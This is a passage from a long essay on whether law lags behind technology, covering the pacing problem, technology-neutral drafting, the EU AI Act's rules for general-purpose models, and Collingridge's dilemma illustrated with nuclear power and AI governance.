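Ogburn expected lags to accumulate but could not show that they did. Marchant and colleagues claim in the title of their 2011 book that the gap between technology and its oversight is growing. They argue that technology keeps accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts get slower.

### Why law-making is slow

Marchant gives a different reason for each institution. A legislature can deal with only a few problems in any session, and it tends to pick the ones in the headlines. Legislators often take up a technical subject only after a disaster. They may not revisit a statute for decades after passing it, and even when they agree that it is out of date, they may not agree on what should replace it.

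To make a rule, an American agency has to produce supporting analyses, answer public comments and then defend the rule in court. Congress and the courts have increased these demands over the years. Administrative lawyers call the resulting slowdown "ossification", though they dispute its extent. Courts are slow partly by design, because following precedent keeps the law stable. A single case can also take years to reach its final appeal. In 2001, the appeal judges in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft ruled on conduct that was six years old, and remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

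All three institutions were involved in one of Marchant's best examples. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, when scientists thought such substances were rare. Tests soon suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but the courts held that only Congress could change the statute, and Congress didn't do so until 1996. The law was slow to change, but the delay left it too strict, which is not what people usually mean when they say that regulators can't keep up.

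In another of his examples, Congress failed to allow for a change that it had itself provided for. In 1990 it imposed requirements on the states according to how far their air exceeded the existing limit for ozone. It had also told the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the requirements no longer made sense. The problem involved neither slowness nor new technology.

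### One diagnosis, two lessons

In an essay for The Bridge (2018), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer builds on a claim from Larry Downes's 2009 book on "the laws of disruption": "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Thierer gives three causes of the gap. He thinks the root cause is that computing keeps getting cheaper and inventors keep combining its products in new ways. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for instance, fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades. The second cause is public demand, because people quickly get used to new tools and resist officials who try to take them away. The third is that American government has become less able to adapt, since it keeps adding programmes and rules on top of old ones.

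Public demand doesn't really belong on this list, because it gives legislators a reason not to act rather than making them slow. That is closer to the power problem in Collingridge's dilemma.

Marchant thought the gap could be closed either by slowing science down or by making the law more adaptable. He thought the first very unlikely for any technology with great economic or military value, so he collected ways to do the second. Thierer largely accepts this diagnosis but worries about it less. He writes that supporters of innovation may see a "pacing benefit", and he generally agrees, because outdated rules would otherwise hold back useful inventions. Downes was even more optimistic. Thierer still wants governments to oversee technology, but by relying on soft law. *Governing Emerging Technology* (Thierer, 2022) calls soft law and decentralised governance the "second-best option", now that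 traditional law-making has become so difficult.

Marchant and Thierer both cite the Microsoft case. Marchant treats the delay as a failure of law, because judges had to decide what to do about software that was already obsolete. Thierer sees it as mostly harmless, arguing that the market solved the problem before the government could when Firefox and Chrome became serious competitors to Microsoft's browser. The timing alone doesn't show that Thierer is right, because Microsoft had by then spent years in court and accepted a settlement, and nobody knows how it would have treated those competitors otherwise.

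Thierer also writes that the pacing problem makes the usual complaints that soft law is too lax or too informal "increasingly irrelevant". This doesn't follow, because writing a voluntary code quickly doesn't help if the code is too weak to change what a company does. In its review of AI programmes, Carnegie Council identified two things that made soft law more effective, neither of which depends on speed: credible indirect enforcement and a perception that the programme was legitimate.

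He makes a stronger argument in a companion piece, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), that new technology strengthens governments too. Modern transport and communications helped the state to grow in the twentieth century, so there is no reason to assume that each new invention weakens it. But he also says there that Collingridge's dilemma implies pre-emptive control of young technologies as the solution. Many later writers draw that lesson, though Collingridge himself recommended decisions that people can easily correct.

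### What new technology does to old law

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) criticises the reflex of calling for new statutes and agencies with each new technology, from the printing press to generative AI. Some inventions do cause legal trouble, but most don't. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the example of the electric can opener, which improved on the manual kind and required no change in the law. She objects to the image of a race between law and technology because it assumes that the progress of each can be measured. A computer chip whose power doubles every two years becomes 32 times as powerful in a decade, but it does not create 32 times as many legal problems.

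Legal problems arise, in her view, when a technology lets people do something they could not do before. She sorts them into four types.

New conduct may need a rule of its own. No older US federal statute required developers to test a powerful AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and bills on the subject were before Congress in late 2026. Legislators could fill a gap like this sooner by acting faster, if they agreed on what to require.

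New technology can also make it unclear how an existing rule applies. In vitro fertilisation made it possible for a woman to give birth to a child who was genetically another woman's, so a law that gave custody to the "mother" was no longer clear. Bennett Moses sees a similar problem with the word "author" when a computer generates the work. With generative AI, the author might be the person who wrote the prompt, the company that built the model, or nobody. This kind of doubt arises with the first such work, however quickly the legislature acts. Legislators can settle who counts as the author, but Bennett Moses, following the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, thinks no wording can rule out every future doubt.

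A rule can also cover too much or too little. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gives an example in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (2025). Google asked Nevada for a law that would let it use its driverless car there. The legislators defined the technology as any case in which a computer does what a driver would do. This suited Google's car, whose computer did all the driving, but it also covered luxury cars that could park themselves or stay in lane. The makers of those cars discovered that they would need special licence plates and an expensive bond, and within a year Nevada had to repeal the law and start again. The legislators had acted early, and their mistake was to write the law around the only driverless car they had seen.

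Finally, a rule can become obsolete because the reason for it has gone. A requirement that every car have a rear-view mirror is pointless if the car drives itself. This type of problem best fits the idea of lag. Bennett Moses gives the example of a California law of 1872, under which a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was conclusively presumed to be the father of her child. Lawyers had been using blood tests as evidence in paternity suits since the 1930s, but California did not let such tests rebut the presumption until 1980. Slowness may not explain the whole delay, because the presumption also protected marriages and the children born into them, and some people may have wanted to keep it for that reason.

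Faster legislation could therefore shorten all four kinds of trouble, but it could not prevent the uncertainty. In Nevada, legislating early helped cause the problem.

One of Bennett Moses's railway cases complicates Ogburn's account of industrial accidents. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that a railway worker had accepted the risks of his job, partly because it thought workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Air brakes and automatic couplers later made the companies better placed to prevent them, but only about one in six of the new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress made such equipment compulsory and denied the old defence to railways that did not use it. Legislators had therefore started to remove one of the employers' defences more than twenty years before 1915, Ogburn's date for the end of the lag. The old doctrine had also affected the technology railways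 used, since a company that did not have to pay for injuries had little reason to buy brakes.

### When the law came first

Meg Leta Jones, a scholar of law and technology, thinks this kind of influence is the main thing the pacing problem leaves out. In *Does Technology Drive Law?* (Jones 2017), she reasons that if a technology's features forced the law to change, the same sequence should appear wherever the technology went: people would start using it, existing law would fall short, and new law would follow. She looks for this sequence in the history of the printing press, camera, computer, internet and drone, and does not find it.

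When the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis proposed a right to privacy in an 1890 article, they were partly anticipating cheap photography and also reacting to an intrusive press. Americans often describe the right as a response to the Kodak camera, but the Kodak of 1888 cost $25, and its owner had to post it back to the company and pay another $10 to have a hundred pictures developed. The camera that almost anyone could afford, the $1 Brownie, did not appear until 1900. In France, the novelist Alexandre Dumas had already gone to court in 1867 over photographs of himself with his mistress. He admitted that he had sold the rights to them, but the court held that a person must be able to withdraw such consent to protect his dignity.

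Computer laws differed from place to place although the machines were much the same. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law for automated processing in 1970. From 1973, Swedes needed official permission to put personal records into machine-readable form. An American government committee recommended broad legislation that same year, but its members saw accurate computer records partly as a way to fix errors in welfare payments. The Privacy Act that Congress passed the next year covered only federal agencies. Patents allow a closer comparison, because the patent laws of the United States and Canada use almost identical words. The United States granted a patent on the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, but Canada's Supreme Court refused one.

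These cases show that a technology does not dictate any particular law, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that law lags behind technology. A believer in the pacing problem could use the same dates to argue that Congress fell far behind Hesse, much as Ogburn measured American accident law against Germany's. Jones also argues that no technology could force legal change by itself, because "technology" always includes the people and institutions around it. If so, her conclusion is true by definition, and the historical cases can't test it.

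Jones's account of how people argue about newness is more useful. At a workshop in Washington in 2016, industry representatives pointed out that ordinary cars already had cruise control and automatic parking, implying that driverless cars were nothing new and needed no new rules. But Jones notes that people also call technologies too innovative to regulate in advance. A company can thus resist regulation by saying either that its product is old or that it is very new. *Constructing AI Speech*, by Kaminski and Jones, applies the same approach to AI. It compares four ways in which law constructs AI, and argues that law shapes the technology according to what a society values.

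Jones was arguing partly against Calo, who had claimed in 2015 that robots were different enough from earlier technologies to need special legal treatment. Calo's 2025 book, *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach*, has a different emphasis. He told Hendrix that technology is a social fact like any other, set apart by people's perception that it is inevitable. The book opens with the Amish, who reject a device if it does not suit their community and sometimes choose an older version that does.

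Calo recommends that lawyers take four steps before proposing a rule. They should define the technology by separating its essential features from those of current products, work out its effects on people and institutions, say by what standard those effects are good or bad, and look for who has the power to change them. A Senate hearing on police drones, at which Calo testified, illustrates why the definition matters. A harmless-looking model that could fly for only fifteen minutes sat on the table throughout, though he thinks the senators were really worried about aerial surveillance in general. He admits that working out the effects is the hardest step, and Collingridge thought people would fail at it.

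### No rule, an unclear rule, or a decision not to regulate

People say that the law is behind when no rule exists, when a rule's meaning is unclear, and when legislators have considered a matter and decided to leave it alone. The law lacks a clear answer only in the first two cases, since in the third the legislators made a decision that the speaker dislikes.

Section 230, a 1996 provision of American law, is a good example of such a decision. It largely frees websites from liability for what their users post. Congress legislated early and chose to protect the websites, so the fact that American courts rarely hold them responsible does not show that the law had fallen behind the internet. In 2011 Marchant thought that regulating nanotechnology would probably be premature, so he would not have counted every missing rule as a failure either.

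When a legislature hasn't regulated a new technology, it can be hard to tell whether it decided not to or is only slow to act. A bill may die because the session ended or because its opponents blocked it. Statutes, votes and committee reports help to show which happened, but legislators who never discuss a subject leave no record of their reasons.

In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) sort these cases by asking whether existing law applies to the new conduct, whether it still achieves its aims there, and which institution has the authority and competence to decide. The last question matters because an agency can't act faster on a problem it has no authority to address. Marchant told ASU News that regulators have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise issues of privacy and autonomy that fall outside their usual work.

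Next, Crootof and Ard want lawmakers to choose deliberately between a permissive approach and a precautionary one, and only then decide whether to stretch an old rule by analogy, write a new one or rethink the whole system. Under a permissive approach, people can use a technology until somebody restricts it, so those it harms have to campaign for a rule, whereas under a precautionary approach those who hope to profit from it have to do so.

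Slow lawmaking leaves a new technology without specific rules if it is legal by default, but delays it if it is banned until regulators allow it. The US Federal Aviation Administration prohibited commercial drones until it had written rules for them, and took so long that American manufacturers complained of losing their lead to other countries. The pacing problem, as people usually describe it, assumes that a new product is legal until someone acts. That is true of most software, but if an AI model needed a licence before release, a slow regulator would hold it back, as happened with drones.

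### Has anyone measured the delay?

This literature contains no sound measurement of how far law trails technology in general, or of whether the gap is growing. Marchant relies on growth figures for various technologies, individual examples of late laws, and statements from experts in many fields that regulators cannot keep up. The growth figures measure technology but not law. The statements show that the belief is common, but people have long held it. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1986 that technical change, once slow, was "now outpacing" the law, and Bennett Moses finds the same complaint about railways. Studies of ossification come closest to a measurement, but they concern how agencies make rules, and a slower agency could still keep up with a technology that changes little.

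A proper study would need an unselected list of inventions, which Ogburn lacked. For each one, researchers would record when a legal problem appeared and when somebody resolved it, and they would need enough decades of cases to see a trend. Their choice of starting date could still decide the result. Warren and Brandeis proposed the right to privacy two years after the first Kodak but ten years before the Brownie, so they were late or early depending on which camera is used. Neither figure measures the delay of an actual law, because they had only published a proposal.

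## Can laws be drafted so that new technology does not outdate them?

Nevada's legislators wrote a law around one driverless car. The usual advice for avoiding mistakes like this is to write technology-neutral law, which regulates conduct or effects without naming a particular technology. *The Law of Unintended Consequences* (Reed, 2007) reports that the European Union began using the term in 1998 and put it into almost every later proposal on information technology. But *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) points out that the people who recommend neutrality don't all mean the same thing by it.

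### What "neutral" means

*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) analyses the slogan of technology neutrality, and Craig's *Technological Neutrality* lists seven meanings that Koops found. Three of them matter most here.

Some people use "technology neutrality" to mean that the same rule should apply to an act however a person does it. Reed has considered calling this "technology indifference", according to a review in Jotwell. The law of fraud is an example.

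Others mean that the law should secure the same effect, which can require different rules for different machines. Legislators can set one maximum noise level for all cars, but electric cars were so quiet that pedestrians did not hear them coming. Keeping pedestrians equally safe also required a minimum noise level, which in practice matters only for quiet cars.

A third meaning is that the law should not favour one product over its rivals. On this view, as Kamecke and Koerber (2008) put it, the market, not the state, should decide which technology succeeds.

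A rule that names no product can still fail this third test. In 2017 five American states legalised delivery robots on pavements after lobbying by Starship Technologies, whose robot weighed about 40 pounds. *Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) compares the states' weight limits: 50 pounds in Virginia, 80 in Florida, Idaho and Wisconsin, and 90 in Ohio. One Wisconsin legislator apparently arrived at 80 by doubling the weight of Starship's robot. A competitor's robot weighed slightly more than 80 pounds, so it was too heavy for at least four of the five states.

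### The case for general rules

General wording can keep a law useful after technology changes. In 1988 Congress protected the privacy of people who rented "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual material". A court later applied the statute to online video, reasoning that Congress cared about what people watched, not how it reached them. The court would have had a much weaker basis for this reading without the words "or similar". Birnhack (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, uses the case to show that courts can stretch old definitions, but only within limits.

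*Law Proofing the Future*, by the American law professor Gregory Dickinson, goes further and argues that legislators rarely need to write new laws, because judges can extend the general common law of fraud, contract and liability for injury case by case. Legislators who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and large companies are well placed to influence what they write. Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that required social media platforms to check their users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. He concludes that legal change should be "rare, modest, and general".

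Dickinson is persuasive about the harm bad statutes do, but Ogburn's industrial accidents are a serious counterexample. General common law failed the injured workers, and they were compensated only after statutes were passed. A lawsuit also comes after the injury, and the plaintiff must prove who caused it. Lawsuits may be good enough when a chatbot defames someone, but they are much less useful when the harm is spread thinly over millions of people or is larger than any company could pay for.

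### The case against

General wording leaves more for courts to decide. Birnhack illustrates this with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's rule against vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric wheelchair. Until a judge decides, a person in a wheelchair doesn't know whether she may go in. Koops sees a trade-off here between making a law last and making it clear to people what the law allows.

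Agreeing on neutrality also doesn't settle how a court should rule. In 2006 Canada's Supreme Court considered whether the *Globe and Mail* could put freelance writers' articles in an electronic database. All the judges accepted that copyright law should be neutral between media. The dissenters thought the database was like a stack of old newspapers on a shelf, so the publisher was entitled to make it. The majority thought the database no longer reproduced the newspaper, only separate articles in which the freelancers held their own rights. Craig attributes the split partly to the two sides' different understandings of neutrality.

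Neutral wording can also hide assumptions about how people use a technology. Reed examined four European directives, on data protection, databases, electronic signatures and electronic money, and found their wording largely neutral. They became outdated anyway because the drafters had built in such assumptions, which he calls business models. The 1995 data protection directive grew out of laws from the 1970s, when an organisation typically had one computer and a few technical staff who could use it. It placed duties on the "controller" who decides why and how to process personal data. Reed points out that nearly every academic in a modern university does that, so on a strict reading nearly all of them would have to notify the authorities.

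The database directive went wrong for a different reason, which is that its drafters wanted to reward investment in databases but assumed that database companies collect other people's data. In 2004 the European Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data did not count as such investment. British horse racing's governing body had generated most of its own data, so it got no protection under the new right. Reed calls this the opposite of what the legislators intended.

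Kaminski (2021), in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene*, borrows the term "imagined regulatory scene" for the typical situation that lawmakers have in mind. Drafters can avoid naming any technology and still write with such a scene in mind. Reed notes that British company law lasted better, but Parliament gave it its modern shape only after businesses had spent years trying out different forms of company. The earlier statutes needed constant amendment.

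Paul Ohm, an American law professor, went further in a 2010 article that Birnhack discusses. He favored surveillance laws that name the technology they cover, because they go out of date and legislators then have to reconsider them. Under a technology-neutral surveillance law, the police can gain a new power whenever someone invents a new way to communicate, without any vote on whether they should have it.

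However, legislators do not always revisit a law when technology changes. Under an American statute of 1986, investigators need only a subpoena to obtain messages that a provider has stored for more than 180 days, though they would need a special warrant to intercept the same messages in transit (McCutcheon, 2024). The 180-day limit made some sense when storage was expensive and few people left old messages on a server, but very little once people kept years of email there. In March 2026, *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) was still asking Congress to repair the statute's gaps with technology-neutral rules. A federal appeals court had already held in 2010 that the constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email. The repair therefore came from an eighteenth-century principle about searches, which gives Dickinson some support.

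### The EU AI Act, step by step

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021 and said the draft's definition of AI was meant to be as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible. The draft sorted AI systems by use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and listing others as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Developers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight.

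The drafters also expected the law to need updates. They put the list of AI techniques in one annex and the high-risk uses in another, and the Commission could amend both by delegated act, a measure the legislators empower it to adopt. But it could add high-risk uses only within eight areas already on the list. The drafters also modelled the scheme on European product-safety law and assumed that a developer sells a system for an intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, since it can draft a poem or screen job applicants.

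This gap was mainly a drafting mistake of the kind Reed describes. The speed of technology does not explain it very well, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, which could already do many different text tasks, ten months before the draft appeared. The drafters had prepared for new techniques and new uses, but not for a change in how companies supplied AI.

EU governments had negotiated duties for general-purpose AI systems before ChatGPT became famous. In November 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the council of member states, proposed text that would have left these systems mostly outside the AI Act. France, the next chair, proposed duties for them in May 2022. The member states agreed a common position that included such duties on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament added its own rules for general-purpose models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany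 and Italy resisted binding rules and preferred codes of conduct, partly to protect young European AI companies. Negotiators settled on binding but tiered duties in December.

Legislators took up the subject because of technical change, but they settled the duties through politics. Slowness even helped, because if they had passed the 2021 draft within a year, Europe would have had an AI law with no specific rules for the models behind ChatGPT.

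The strictest tier covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Computation is a convenient proxy because a developer can estimate it before training, while dangerous abilities can be tested only once a model exists. But nobody had shown that danger begins at 10²⁵, and an American executive order issued a few weeks before the deal had set its reporting threshold ten times higher.

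The proxy becomes less accurate because the link between computation and ability keeps changing. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train could then be matched with 10²⁵ two years later, and with 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, a year after that. Developers can also get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each question, which does not count as training. In these ways the threshold can become too lax. It can become too strict at the same time, as cheaper chips bring more models over it, including some that are no longer remarkable.

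The legislators anticipated some of this. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. This is close to Koops's recommendation of a general test with concrete rules under it that are reviewed periodically.

The next delay was deliberate. Duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, because legislators had written a year's gap into the Act to give companies and a new regulator time to prepare. That gap is therefore not evidence that law cannot keep up. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026.

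The high-risk duties were the oldest part of the scheme but were scheduled to take effect last, most of them on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July. According to The National Law Review, it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission said it sought the delay because European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and because several countries had not appointed regulators. Companies had also lobbied for a pause, and governments worried about competitiveness were receptive.

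So the high-risk duties were delayed because institutions were slow and politicians were willing to wait, not because AI had made the duties obsolete. A system that screens job applicants can discriminate in 2026 much as it could in 2021. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, while the amendment that delayed the duties took about eight months. The amendment was much shorter, but European legislators can evidently act quickly when enough of them agree.

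### What the remedies cost

A sunset clause gives legislators the second look that Ohm wanted, on a fixed date. Section 702, an American law on the surveillance of foreigners abroad, expires unless Congress renews it. In 2026 members of both parties repeatedly blocked extensions that lacked reforms, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. However, expiry can be less of a threat than it looks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *a bad few weeks for mass surveillance* explains that a court approved the current surveillance certifications in March 2026, and that they stay valid for about a year even if the statute lapses. For AI, the larger problem is that a sunset clause favors people who want no law. Supporters of a safety rule would have to win a new vote every few years, and opponents could end the rule just by preventing that vote.

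Delegated powers are quicker, since the Commission can change the computation threshold without reopening the whole Act. The Parliament or the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by three more. Delegation is less democratic, however, because officials make decisions that may impose heavy duties on a company or release it from them. Legislators can also delegate only the adjustments they have thought of, and in 2021 nobody had given the Commission a way to add general-purpose models.

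Technical standards let engineers supply detail that legislators lack, and a standards body can revise them without a new statute. But company staff write much of their content, and a law that depends on standards can't be applied until they are ready. This has already caused a long delay for Europe's duties on high-risk AI.

Principles-based rules probably last longest. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and that requirement could still make sense in twenty years. But it gives developers little practical guidance, so the Act also provided for a voluntary code of practice to fill in the details. The code was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, about three weeks before the duties began. It applies the principle to the models of that year, so someone will have to revise it. This is why Bennett Moses thinks we should expect neutrality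 from the legal system as a whole, including the agencies, courts and law reform bodies that keep statutes working after they are drafted, rather than from a single statute.

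## Why is a technology hard to control both early and late?

The EU AI Act lets the Commission update parts of the law, but only for the kinds of change its drafters had thought of in 2021. Collingridge would have expected this. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his 1980 statement of the dilemma: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once people can see the need, he added, change is expensive, difficult and slow.

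### Time, knowledge and power

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, find three assumptions behind the dilemma.

Collingridge assumes that a technology has an early stage and then a late one. Liebert and Schmidt note that he is not very specific about either, so people can dispute whether the car was still at an early stage in 1908.

Collingridge's dilemma assumes that nobody can foresee a technology's social effects until it is in wide use. His reason was that a technology's future development "depends upon a whole bundle of unknown factors".

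The Collingridge dilemma assumes that somebody outside the technology, such as a legislature, has the power to steer it at first but not later. Liebert and Schmidt think this assumption is out of date. Researchers and funders also steer a technology from inside, and much modern research starts with a practical purpose, which people can debate before they know the consequences. For example, several AI companies say they intend to build systems that can do most human work, and people can discuss whether that is a good aim without forecasting its effects.

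Knowledge and power also affect each other. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, by the environmental law professor Edward Parson, describes a similar problem in fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can catch without ruining the stock, and political pressure favours the optimistic estimates that allow more fishing. A growing industry can therefore delay agreement about a harm as well as resist the remedy.

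### Two dates

The dilemma is easier to test if we mark two dates: when people know enough about a harm to justify acting, and when changing the technology becomes too costly. If the knowledge comes first, the time between them is the control window.

On a strict reading of the dilemma, change always becomes too costly before anyone knows about the harm, so there is never a window for control. Croy reconstructs the argument roughly this way, with the conclusion that control is either impossible or not feasible. On a loose reading, there is often a short window. Collingridge's wording favours the loose reading. He called control "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which implies that it is sometimes possible, and a "costly and slow" change is still possible.

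Suppose that changing a technology costs $1 million when it is new, and that the cost doubles every year. Eight years later, when a harm is discovered, change costs $256 million. If living with the harm would cost $1 billion, change is still worthwhile for almost two more years. If it would cost only $100 million, change stopped being worthwhile during the seventh year, before anyone knew about the harm. The same technology can therefore leave time for worthwhile change after one harm is discovered but not after another.

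The window also has to be long enough to use. If a legislature needs three years to pass a law, a two-year window is too short.

### Deciding under ignorance

Responsible innovation is an approach to steering research while it is under way. Genus and Stirling find that writers on the subject take little from Collingridge's advice except corrigibility, which means correcting mistakes quickly and cheaply.

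Collingridge distrusted forecasting because he thought that early in a technology's life, people cannot list all the possible outcomes of a choice. He called this deciding under ignorance. Decision theorists, by contrast, often assume that people can list the outcomes and give each one a probability. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge held that people make progress by finding their errors. Since nobody can show in advance that a decision is right, he wanted people to make decisions that do little damage if they turn out to be wrong.

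He called such decisions corrigible, and also described them in several overlapping ways. A controllable system responds quickly to adjustment and has a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy. A flexible choice keeps other options open. A system is insensitive to error if a mistaken decision costs little more than the right one would have.

A city that needs more electricity might, for example, choose between one large power station and twenty small ones. If it builds the small ones in stages and demand turns out lower than expected, it can stop after six. If one breaks down, the city loses only a small part of its supply. But electricity from small stations may cost more, and Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive.

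Croy's main objection is that nobody can know early on how much extra it is worth paying for flexibility. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution from cars, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge's partial answer was that people can judge flexibility from the system itself. The city's planners can see that the large station will take longer to build, whatever happens to demand, so they know which option is more flexible, but not whether the flexibility is worth an extra 5 per cent or 50.

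Croy concludes that people should keep at least some corrigible options among those they develop, but that a less flexible approach can be reasonable when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS cure. This is more practical than Collingridge's rule. Liebert and Schmidt worry that applying Collingridge's criteria strictly might stop people from developing new technologies at all.

### Nuclear power as the worked case

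In 1983 Collingridge published a book about nuclear power in Britain, the United States and France. He thought nuclear power was a prime example of an inflexible technology, partly because reactors take so long to build. Suppose a country orders one reactor a year and each takes ten years to complete. It will have ordered ten before the first one produces any electricity. If a design fault appears after the first has run for five years, fifteen reactors will have it, some of them still unfinished.

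Nuclear reactors are large and expensive, and they depend on special infrastructure such as uranium enrichment plants. A utility therefore spends most of the money before it can learn whether building the reactor was a sound decision. Reactors then become entrenched as other investments and habits come to depend on the electricity they supply.

Collingridge thought energy planners were caught in what he called a "hedging circle". They feared shortages, so they forecast high demand and built large stations to meet it. Consumers used more electricity because it was plentiful, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Saving energy or building smaller plants seemed riskier throughout.

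Competition makes correction harder when rivals all try to perfect the same technology and nobody explores alternatives. Experts can also make correction harder. Collingridge thought they tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that commissioned their work. Sometimes a few of them dominate a field. In the 1930s, for example, Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment and also worked for the company that made the lead additive for petrol. His findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure.

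Collingridge hoped that people would avoid inflexible technologies once they recognised them. But governments may have liked nuclear power partly because a few large, expensive plants suited central control. If so, pointing out that reactors were inflexible would not have put them off.

### How well has the dilemma held up?

Collingridge's cases came mainly from the 1960s and 1970s. Parson, writing in about 2016, looked at what had happened since. He describes three kinds of risk that industrial democracies have managed fairly well and three that they have found much harder.

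| Kind of risk | Examples | Knowledge | Control | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar way of causing harm | Fumes from combustion, industrial waste | Good | Industry resists, but rules usually catch up | Good |
| Rare disasters in systems with built-in precautions | Nuclear power, civil aviation | Weak, but improves with experience | Strong | Good |
| Catastrophe caused by research itself | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders | Very weak | Strong | Good, or lucky |
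| Newly discovered way of causing harm | Smog, damage to the ozone layer | Arrives late | Hard, because the product is already in wide use | Slow and contentious |
| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones, climate engineering | Weak | Hard, because rules must reach people's behaviour | Difficult |
| Weakly defined technology | AI, synthetic biology, nanotechnology | Weak | Rules miss their target or are easy to evade | Difficult |

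Governments can sometimes control a technology after it is established, contrary to the strict reading of the dilemma. In 1974 two chemists reported that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The industry was already large and resisted controls, but in 1987 governments agreed to cut production and later agreed to end it.

Car exhaust fits two rows of the table because people already knew about the fumes, but not how they produced smog. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit discovered that process in Los Angeles smog in the 1950s. Parson thinks a newly discovered way of causing harm is a better sign of trouble ahead than a new technology.

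His evidence on nuclear safety is the most striking, because Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma more strongly than any other technology. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 exposed the public to so little radiation that no deaths are projected. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident in 1986, and a United Nations estimate projects about 4,000 more deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone, more than three times the projected total for Chernobyl.

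Parson counts practically no radiation deaths among the public from Fukushima in 2011, and about fifty deaths from the evacuation. The evacuation figure leaves out much of the later harm. Fukushima prefecture has since certified more than 2,000 deaths as related to the disaster's aftermath, many among elderly evacuees.

Parson argues that reactors have a good safety record because strong control made up for weak knowledge. There are relatively few reactors, technically competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes making them safe. Engineers could add several layers of protection without knowing exactly which failure they would have to stop. Civil aviation has many more sites, but its designs are highly standardised and its operators carefully track minor failures.

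In Collingridge's terms, the engineers made reactors less sensitive to error without making the decision to build them easier to reverse. A country can still give up an entrenched technology, but it took Germany twelve years. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its reactors by 2022, and it closed the last one in April 2023.

Parson sorted his cases after he knew how most of them had turned out, so his scheme needs testing on new cases. He also concedes that good luck may explain some of the successes. In the 1970s biologists paused some early genetic engineering experiments, assessed the danger, tightened laboratory rules and resumed. No catastrophe followed, but the outcome would have been the same if they had misjudged a small risk and been lucky.

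### Is AI a weakly defined technology?

Parson put AI in the table's last row because one name covers many different activities. That still makes it hard to regulate "AI" as a whole. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay, reports that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas is sceptical of banning AI techniques, because a technique may have good uses as well as bad ones, or may not correspond neatly to particular harms. A ban on neural networks, for example, would cover spam filters and medical scanners as well as models that can write cyberattacks.

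The most powerful systems, however, have become easier to identify since Parson wrote. A leading model in 2026 has a name, a version number and a developer that trained it on a very large number of chips. Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?* that advanced chips and data centres are expensive and geographically concentrated. In this respect, training such a model is more like running a nuclear power station than the scattered activities Parson had in mind.

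But AI largely lacks two things that helped control reactors and genetic engineering. Almost everyone agrees that reactors need strict safety controls, whereas American politicians still disagree about whether to have binding federal rules for AI. Governments could influence genetic engineering because they paid for much of the research, but private companies pay for most of the work on leading AI models.

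It makes more sense to place particular AI risks in the table than AI as a whole. The pollution from a data centre's electricity supply is a familiar kind of harm. Emotional attachment to a chatbot belongs with smartphones because it depends on how users respond. Training a leading model resembles the dangerous research in the third row, though with weaker public control. If the developer then publishes the model for anyone to download and modify, its use becomes as diffuse as anything Parson described.

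### What keeps AI corrigible

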